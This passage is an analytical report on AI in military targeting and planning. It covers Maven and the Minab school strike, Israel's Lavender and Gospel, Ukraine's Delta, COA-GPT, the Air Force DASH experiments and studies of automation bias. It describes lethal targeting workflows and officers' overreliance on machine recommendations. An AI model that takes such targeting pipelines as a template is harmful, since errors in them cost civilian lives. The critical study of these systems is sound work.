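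Other technology also changed in the nineteen years between the two teams. Much of what Maven does in the river example, such as putting everything on one map and sending coordinates straight to the artillery, does not need AI. Much of DART's benefit may likewise have come from a good editor and a map rather than from AI.

Even so, a large saving is believable. Suppose each team handles 100 targets a day and everyone works 12 hours. Each target gets 240 hours of work with 2,000 people, but only 2.4 hours with 20. Most of the lost hours were probably spent on copying, formatting and telephoning, which can be cut without harm, but some were spent checking other people's information, a loss the slogan obscures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", and that leaders may underestimate how many people and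 how much time a judgement still needs.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. Terrill reports that Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The Pentagon's figure for the first weeks is 13,000, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic.

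These numbers cover all targets struck, without separating those that software found from those already on a list. If both early figures are about right, the forces hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and about 330 on each of the next three. That drop would fit an opening attack that drew on a list prepared over years, but a shortage of aircraft or missiles could also explain it, and both figures are minimums.

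Maven shortened target preparation. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they served the operation's objectives. People involved in a later Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Centcom commander Admiral Brad Cooper said in March that advanced AI tools reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

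The role of language models is less certain. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. Albergotti says that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

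The two descriptions may be closer than they look. A model that reads the files on several thousand known sites and returns the most important thousand has "suggested" them, even though analysts chose every site long before. Reading certainly makes up the bulk of the work. Officials told Terrill's publication that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need eight hours to read them. People can check summaries of that much material against the originals only by sampling.

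### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), though other counts differ somewhat. More than 120 members of Congress soon wrote to the Pentagon about the use of AI in the strikes, and Livingstone reports that lawmakers asked whether Maven had picked the school.

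Most of the detail about what went wrong comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously to reporters. The Los Angeles Times published their account in September. The Decoder and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) repeat it, so the three articles should count as one piece of evidence.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered that database record into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's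 recommended targets for the first day included the site.

In terms of the six functions, the problem began before ingestion, because Maven never received the note and so could not connect it with the record. A comparison of old and new satellite images could have exposed the mistake, but under the practice Albergotti describes, a reviewer has to notice something odd and then request the comparison. It is unclear whether anybody did, and a reviewer who saw only the current image and an old label had little reason to request one.

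The officials also blamed overreliance on Maven by some Centcom personnel, who expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though that does not make its earlier absence a malfunction.

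There were also fewer people who could have caught the mistake. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review was never compulsory but had become routine, and none of the teams reviewed Minab. The officials could not say whether a review would have flagged the problem.

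Albergotti reported in March that, according to former officials, people had failed to update the target data. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search turned up the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Both early accounts agree with the later one that the record was stale. But the military did have AI in Maven, and nobody had set it to search for schools, which weakens Albergotti's argument.

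The wrong information about the school was in a record that people had made and not corrected. The public evidence does not show that a model misidentified the school or that software decided to attack it. The software may still have contributed by moving that record to a strike list within minutes, when staff would once have spent hours handling it. Only the inquiry's full report could settle how much this mattered.

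The Pentagon has not published that report. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. A general from outside Centcom took over the investigation. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026), he submitted a first version of the report in April and Centcom has held it since. Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that Democratic senators demanded in July that the findings be released within a week. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November.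 By 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission faulted the United States for failing to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission called these failures reckless and worse than negligence. It reached a similar conclusion about a same-day strike at Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. The mission investigates but does not try cases. The Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

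It is still unclear whether such software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it could do either, depending on how well armies implement and supervise it. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which cause occasional dreadful accidents but, he says, far fewer than human drivers. Researchers can count car accidents per mile, but to measure the effect of AI on air strikes, an outsider would need the number of targets, the share that AI helped to select and an honest count of the dead, and armies rarely release all three. Even a lower error rate might not reduce civilian deaths. If software halves the share of wrong targets but lets an air force strike three times as many, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

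### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used two targeting systems in Gaza that are comparable to Maven. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marked people. Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning model that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

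One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of these targets, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said a sample check had found about one in ten to be wrong. If that rate held throughout, the list wrongly included some 3,700 people. The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts examined each target independently.

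A New York Times investigation of December 2024 placed more emphasis on orders. On 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, Israel's high command authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a single strike, even on an ordinary fighter. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian to be hurt, and the limit rarely rose to ten. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully. The officers who spoke to Abraham had also described limits of 15 or 20 civilians for junior fighters, so the two investigations differ mainly in emphasis.

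The difference in emphasis matters for the remedy. A longer review might have removed some wrongly marked people from Lavender's list, but it would have done little to protect the neighbours of a correctly marked man, because the order already allowed officers to put them at risk.

Commanders also influence the list by choosing the score above which a person counts as a target. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 10,000 score above 70. A commander who runs out of targets can make the list ten times as long by lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70, but the model's confidence in the added names is lower. An officer who then reviews each name may not know that the cut-off has changed.

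The Israeli case therefore differs from Minab, where the known failure is an old record about one building. The reported failures in Gaza are a model's errors about people, a very short check, and a high tolerance for civilian deaths, of which only the first is a property of the software.

### Delta and China's systems

Ukraine's Delta system is more like Maven's shared map than its target recommendations. It grew out of work by volunteers and soldiers after Russia's first invasion in 2014. Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, scouts and civilians on a map that soldiers can open on a tablet. Civilians can send sightings through a chatbot on their phones. Because small units see much the same picture as their brigade, a drone crew can often find and attack a vehicle without waiting for a higher headquarters to recommend it.

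Some of the recognition is automatic. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that a program called Avengers, which searches drone video for vehicles, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. These are detections, so the same tank may be counted several times if drones film it repeatedly. The figure indicates how much video the program processes, but not how many targets it found that soldiers had not already spotted.

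There are documents and laboratory claims about Chinese systems, but hardly any record of their use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with both strategic and tactical decision support. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment, some of them for command and decision support. These contracts show what the Chinese military wanted to buy, but not whether the products worked or whether any headquarters adopted them.

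Chinese performance claims also warrant caution. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a system on a language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The researchers said that it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would need 48 hours. That team would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, whereas an American staff needs half an hour for a single turn of a war game. Seventeen seconds is too short for the kind of analysis a staff does before it commits a division. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have not been tested against an enemy who hides vehicles, moves them at night or sets out decoys.

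## Machine-generated plans and how good they are

The researchers in Xi'an claimed that their software assesses a scenario in about five milliseconds. A computer can work that fast if assessing a scenario means adding up a score. Whether the plan with the highest score is a good one depends on what the score counts and which facts about the two forces the software has.

### From a mission to a ranked list

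Software that writes courses of action usually encodes the mission, generates options, scores them and ranks them. The mission might be for a division to attack across a river within 72 hours.

Encoding turns the mission into data. The software needs a list of units with their positions and strengths, a map with travel times, a set of constraints and a goal. A constraint might be that the bridge carries 100 vehicles an hour, and the goal might be to get as many battalions as possible across by the deadline. Feasibility is the easiest to encode of the five tests a course of action must pass. If a plan sends 600 vehicles over the bridge in four hours, the software can reject it because the crossing would take six. Acceptability is much harder to encode, because somebody has to decide in advance how many casualties the crossing is worth.

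Machine-generated plans can come from a search program or a language model. A search program tends to produce many plans that differ only slightly, such as the same attack at four o'clock and at six. A language model writes a plan from the doctrine and the mission in its input. Its plans may differ more from one another, but nothing in the method ensures that they are feasible, so other software has to check details such as whether a bridge can carry the vehicles meant to cross it.

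A simulation or a formula then scores each option, and the software sorts the list by score. The sorting rule includes a judgement about risk that is easy to miss. Suppose the northern attack gets five battalions across in every simulated run, while the southern one gets six across in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth. If the software sorts by average, the southern attack comes first with 5.4 battalions. A commander who must avoid a complete failure might still prefer the northern one, but would need to see the failed runs to make that choice.

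Park and colleagues' 2026 architecture would show the commander more than an average. It ranks options by probability of success, expected losses and the reliability of the estimate, and marks the phase in which each option gains or loses its advantage. For large formations, it replaces individual soldiers and vehicles with a combat-power number for each unit on a grid. This makes a campaign small enough to simulate but, like the Army's force ratios, leaves out morale and fatigue unless someone has built them into the number.

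The scoring in this design is its weakest part. Park and colleagues think today's rule-based simulations are too simple, and they want to replace them with a model trained on the best courses of action from tactical discussions, doctrine and past battles. Such a model could give a plan a high score for resembling doctrine, even if the plan wouldn't work. They also suggest using the same model to generate the enemy's options, after training it on enemy doctrine. If the model omits civilian barges as a way to cross a river, it will omit them for both sides, and the war game won't expose the gap. Park and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they list data supply and model validation among the open problems.

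### COA-GPT

An earlier and much simpler program has been tested. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the U.S. Army's research laboratory used GPT-4 Turbo to plan a river crossing. OpenAI has since replaced that language model several times.

The model's instructions described it as a commander's assistant and included a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of the forms of attack and defence. The model then received the mission (cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner), the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of each unit's type, side and position. Within seconds it returned a plan with a name, a short description of the strategy and one order for every unit. It could only order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

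The instructions also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. A plan met the fifth test, completeness, if every unit had an order. A language model can write that a plan is feasible without calculating anything, so Goecks and Waytowich needed a simulator to find out whether it was.

The test used StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with the ranges, speeds and strengths of its units changed to resemble tanks, infantry and helicopters. Sixteen friendly units attacked 17 enemy ones. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed therefore earns a net 10 points, a trade that a commander with no replacements might not want.

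The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert. It did better than earlier programs that had learned the game by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles, and unlike them it could handle a new map without retraining. That is a good result for a model that had never practised the scenario, but several features of the test limit the conclusions it supports.

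Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version and simulated each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs amount to a test of five plans. Scores rose after two rounds of human feedback, which followed a fixed script. The second-round feedback was to send only the scout unit to one particular bridge, split the ground forces into two groups and direct them at the enemy's two artillery units. That feedback already contained most of a plan, so the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit for the higher scores.

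COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than any of the methods Goecks and Waytowich compared it with. They suggest that this is because its units followed a single order to the end, whereas the expert steered units with a mouse throughout the battle. If so, the 3.4 per cent gap may understate how good COA-GPT's plan was, because the expert's result also reflects constant supervision. However, the enemy was very easy to plan against. Its ground units went to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, and its aircraft flew the same patrol each time. Nobody tried to beat the plan, as the intelligence officer does in a staff war game.

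### Matching aircraft to targets

Software has a clearer advantage in assigning forces to tasks. Suppose an air headquarters has two targets and two packages, each a group of aircraft with its weapons and crews. The table gives each package's chance of destroying each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Package A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Package B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Sending aircraft A to target 2 and aircraft B to target 1 destroys 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 targets on average. A hurried planner might take the best single match first and send A to target 1, which leaves B with target 2 and lowers the average to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.

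A planner with two packages can compare both possible assignments on paper. Fifty packages have too many possible assignments to compare this way, but mathematicians have had a quick and exact method for this kind of simple pairing since the 1950s. Tankers, escorts and timings complicate the problem, and programs then usually have to use heuristics.

Adding the two scores treats both targets as equally important. If target 1 is worth *w* times as much as target 2, the hurried plan scores 0.9*w* + 0.3 and the other plan scores 0.8*w* + 0.8, so the hurried plan is better once *w* exceeds 5. If target 1 is a missile launcher about to fire and target 2 is a warehouse, the planner who took the best match may have been right, and a program that didn't weight the targets would have given the commander the wrong plan.

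The scores can be fairly inaccurate without changing which plan is best. Package B's chance against target 1 could be as low as just above 0.4, and the 1.6 plan would still beat the hurried one, though with a smaller total. A missing fact does more damage. If B's crew is not qualified on the weapon that target 1 requires, and the database does not show this, B's true score against target 1 is zero. The 1.6 plan cannot be flown, and the best plan left is the hurried one, with 1.2. If the headquarters learns about the crew only after sending out the order, too late to switch the packages, A attacks target 2 alone and the total is 0.8, which is worse than the hurried plan.

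Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a case much like this. A target requires four long-range cruise missiles of a type that only some crews are qualified to use. The software finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The match is perfect on those facts, but unless the system includes the pilots' qualifications, someone still has to call the squadron and ask.

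### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has compared planning software with its own personnel in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software companies and an in-house team had a week or two to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. The Air Force calls the resulting plans courses of action, but they are much smaller than a division's plan. A typical problem was to plan one airstrike or redirect aircraft after an attack on their home base.

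*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, describes the first experiment, held in April 2025. Battle managers worked through a scenario without help, then through a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone had, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Errors were about as common as before. Practice in the first round could explain part of the improvement. Giving half of the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

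DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, tested the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon against a known target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project's leadership, told reporters that people had produced three options in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) puts the difference in time per option at 400-fold. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put the gain at 16-fold. The lower figure may be an average that includes slower systems.

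General Claude added that some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a program might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would block its view. As with the unqualified crew, the match looks good until somebody adds a fact that the program did not take into account. A tired officer could overlook such a mistake. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time for proper checks, and expected people to have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

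The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The two accounts are compatible if people also made many mistakes. If one change would have removed more than 20 of the 30 percentage points of error, a single fault caused most of the invalid recommendations in that case. An officer who compares ten such recommendations and finds that they agree has learned very little, because they may all contain the same mistake.

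Henley also reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. Even General Claude's ten options would take 20 minutes to check at two minutes apiece, which is longer than people needed to write three of their own. In practice the officer would read only the first few, so much of the choice would depend on how the software ranked them. Collins reports that the software did rank its recommendations, by the situation and the commander's intent. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the computer sorts and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes only the final decisions.

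### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In DASH-3, in autumn 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable. Henley reported these figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a release of January 2026.

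Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in a later interview, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers gave the crews an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as investigating a strange electronic signal or protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work with classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified substitutes. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers, and people forgot parts of it under pressure.

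These conditions may be fair, since wars also present tired people with unfamiliar problems. That is why a program that stores every table is useful. But the 48 per cent does not measure how well experienced planners do their usual work.

The 97 per cent belongs to the best of the competing systems, and picking the best of several inflates a score even if they are all equally good. If seven systems each have an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and each produces 30 plans, the best of the seven will score about 89 per cent on average by luck alone. The gap between 48 and 97 is far too wide for luck to explain all of it. Still, a headquarters that buys such a system needs to know how the typical one performed, or how the winner does on a fresh set of problems. The human figure appears to be an average over all the crews, so it would be fairer to compare it with the systems' average,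 or to compare the best system with the best crew.

Henley does not name the people who judged whether a plan was viable, or give their criteria or the number of plans, though a score that rounds to 97 per cent requires at least 29. It matters a good deal whether the judges knew which plans came from software, since "tactically valid" is partly an opinion. Scoring each plan separately is also questionable, because a commander needs only one that works. If a crew writes three options, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, and the mistakes in them are unrelated, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is viable. The viability rate also does not measure whether the crew could recognise the good one.

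DASH-3 doesn't show whether developers had fixed the weather problem. According to Henley, the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The organisers also watched for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements language models sometimes produce, and observed none. This is encouraging, although a model can stick to 20 pages of verified text far more easily than to the mixture of reports that reaches a real headquarters. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which may be a better guide to daily use than the headline figure.

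Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operations, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Connecting the steps also compounds errors. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and nobody caught them, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes.

In 2026, the Air Force began connecting tools from the earlier events in an experiment called MASH (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions and better cooperation between people and software. Another DASH event followed, which the Air Force announced in September (Executive Gov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer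 led a mixed crew, and the Air Force's research laboratory supplied a program that lets competing companies' tools run in the same test environment. The Air Force could use that program to give every tool the same problems and publish all the scores, not just the best one.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

DASH tested small problems under time limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco instead examine which parts of an existing operational-level process, the planning of a day's air attacks, software could shorten. American planners follow a 72-hour timetable for this work that dates from the Vietnam War.

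| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Product | Possible use of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | The commander's priorities | Not covered by the study |
| Target list | 60 to 36 | One ranked list of targets | A shared record in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan of aircraft, weapons and targets | People choose the weapons, software assigns and schedules the aircraft |
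| Orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and supporting documents | Nearly automatic drafting |

The target list takes so long to prepare partly because commands keep separate copies of it. Classification rules and poor communications often prevent everyone from editing one file. If one command moves a target to the list of protected sites, another may keep using yesterday's spreadsheet and bomb the site. A shared record would help even without AI.

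In this proposal, people still choose the weapons. To avoid negotiating over every aircraft, squadrons usually promise a fixed number of flights a day with a general-purpose load. Planners call a squadron only if a target needs something unusual. Software could show the answers to both planners and squadrons.

Allocation is the same problem as packages A and B, but with hundreds of targets. It takes 12 to 18 hours, according to a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. That figure is old, although a 2024 manual describes much the same process. Software might cut the time to a few hours. Drafting the orders is tedious because each aircraft needs a call sign, radio frequencies, and a time and place to meet a tanker. Software can fill in these details quickly, and people would then mainly review them.

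If allocation fell to three hours and the orders to one, planners would save 14 to 20 hours, but the cycle would still take 52 to 58 hours. Getting much below two days would mean cutting the 24 hours spent on the target list, where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect gains like those the XVIII Airborne Corps made with Maven, or the 12 hours squadrons have between receiving the order and flying. Staff spend some of that time deciding what to bomb, as well as copying between files.

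The greater benefit may be in making late changes to a plan. One of the two watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly get frustrated that a couple of dozen known targets had to wait three or four days after they became urgent. A few aircraft stand by for unexpected targets, but not enough for dozens. Adding a target to a finished plan takes aircraft from another target, which changes the schedule for their escorts, their tankers and the other aircraft those tankers refuel. People can seldom work out all these changes in a day. A program could recalculate the schedule in minutes and show what each change would disrupt.

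### Ammunition and the missing data

Faster targeting also uses up ammunition faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the resupply of Army artillery into four steps: forecasting how much ammunition the guns will need, checking how much they have, ordering the difference and planning its delivery. Maven already contains the planned targets, which provide much of the forecast. If it also had data on current stocks and the state of the depots, it could keep a draft order up to date for an officer to approve. To plan delivery, it would need a map of usable and reasonably safe roads, which Army engineers are working on.

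The second step is the most likely to spoil the others. Suppose a rocket battery reported 40 rockets at six in the morning, has fired 24 since then, and will need 30 tonight. It has 16 left and is 14 short, but going by the report it has ten to spare. A program working from that report would, within minutes, produce a well-organized delivery plan that sent the trucks to another battery.

This is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry more about getting data than about writing software. Delivery companies can reschedule thousands of parcels because they keep one current record of every vehicle, warehouse and driver. The American military has made good progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units, but much less in sharing ordinary facts such as which trucks have drivers, which aircraft have spare fuel tanks, or how many of a ship's missile cells work. Units often treat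 these facts as office paperwork.

DASH-3 suggests the same. Ohlund said that the company behind the 97 per cent viability rate had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its program could use. That was possible with a 20-page package that did not change during the experiment. In an air headquarters, hundreds of units would have to do similar work and repeat it whenever something changed. Nobody has yet published a test of how far the viability rate falls when the files are late, incomplete or contradictory.

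Orders to share data have not been enough so far. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago, a deputy secretary issued new guidance in 2021, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026 to enforce the existing rules. The units that hold the data understandably worry that outsiders may misread a figure whose limits only the unit knows, or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose letting these units help decide how the software uses their data. The units would also have to keep the data current, since a crew's qualification can lapse between the time the air tasking order is drafted and the flight.

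## How staff use machine advice

If a crew's qualification lapses after the software has matched the crew to a target, the outdated assignment reaches the flight line unless an officer notices it. Officers who have seen the software make hundreds of correct matches may not check, while others may distrust it so much that they redo correct work. Researchers have measured both habits, mostly in students and members of the public, and two air defence accidents show how much harm these habits can do.

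### Accepting bad advice, rejecting good advice

Automation bias means following machine advice that is wrong, which psychologists call an error of commission, or missing something because the machine raised no alert, which they call an error of omission. Suppose the division's software labels a column of civilian lorries as bridging vehicles. An officer who sends the lorries' position to the rocket battery without opening the photograph commits an error of commission. If the software misses real bridging vehicles, and the officer doesn't watch the drone video because the map shows no marker, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the officer to check.

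Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct machine advice. An officer who has seen the software mistake a hay wagon for a tank may ignore a later warning that is correct.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. One bad outcome does not prove automation bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and an officer cannot check its advice, it is sensible to follow it, and the officer will still be wrong five times.

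Better software can make its mistakes harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 300 recommendations and found nothing wrong has good reason to check the next one less carefully.

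In a hypothetical case, an old system gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and a wary officer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A new system gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, but the officer has come to trust it and catches four, so 16 get through. The software makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20 per cent. The new system is still better, but a headquarters that assumed its officers would keep catching 80 per cent of errors would have expected four to get through, a quarter of the actual number.

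### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. A guide showed them three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds, learning immediately after each whether they were right, and then ten timed rounds. In the five easier timed rounds, the aircraft was partly obscured and they had ten seconds to decide. In the five harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden and they had seven seconds.

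After most answers, participants received advice from a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The teammate was also described as either having undergone extensive testing and training or still undergoing both. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
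| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Probability of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two middle rows both show how often participants accepted wrong advice, but they use different denominators. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public ones, all from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Those totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which AI advice, right or wrong, would have appeared. If they do include both kinds, the advice was right in about half of the trials, where participants could not make this error. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a model that uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts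 for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Leaving out the trials with right advice roughly halves the denominator and so doubles the rate. A headquarters that wants to know how often its staff will accept a bad recommendation needs the larger figures.

The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors. But the model's uncertainty range is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

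The last row is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it, so a cadet who began with the right answer, received correct advice and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected the advice. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, 45 per cent of all trials is nearly 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice. That is hard to believe as a measure of distrust among cadets who got 77 per cent right in practice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore weak.

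### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, makes officers better judges of machine advice. This fits well with the finding that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young public sample hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

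But the two groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on the year, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. The second point is hard to believe of university-educated people under 25, many of whom spent those three years using chatbots and seeing their mistakes. Some of the cadets' caution may come from having taken the survey three years later.

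The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing can quite reasonably take advice from a well-tested algorithm, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. But wrong advice can only mislead people who start with the right answer, so the cadets had more chances to be misled. If the timed rounds went like the practice ones, wrong advice misled about 18 of every 52 members of the public who were right at first, and about 8 of every 77 such cadets. By this rough estimate, the public was misled about three times as often as the cadets, rather than twice as often.

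The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores. In the same model, people with more background in AI did not make significantly fewer errors, which is some evidence against AI teaching as the explanation. The remaining possible explanations are military training in general, the selection of cadets, their motivation and the year of the survey. To separate these causes, researchers could give half of a cadet class the AI training and test everyone in the same month.

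The experiment did not measure omissions. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice came, so nobody could miss something by waiting for an alert. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven often sees the recommendation first. The rates could well be higher in a headquarters.

### Nine thousand people and a hundred officers

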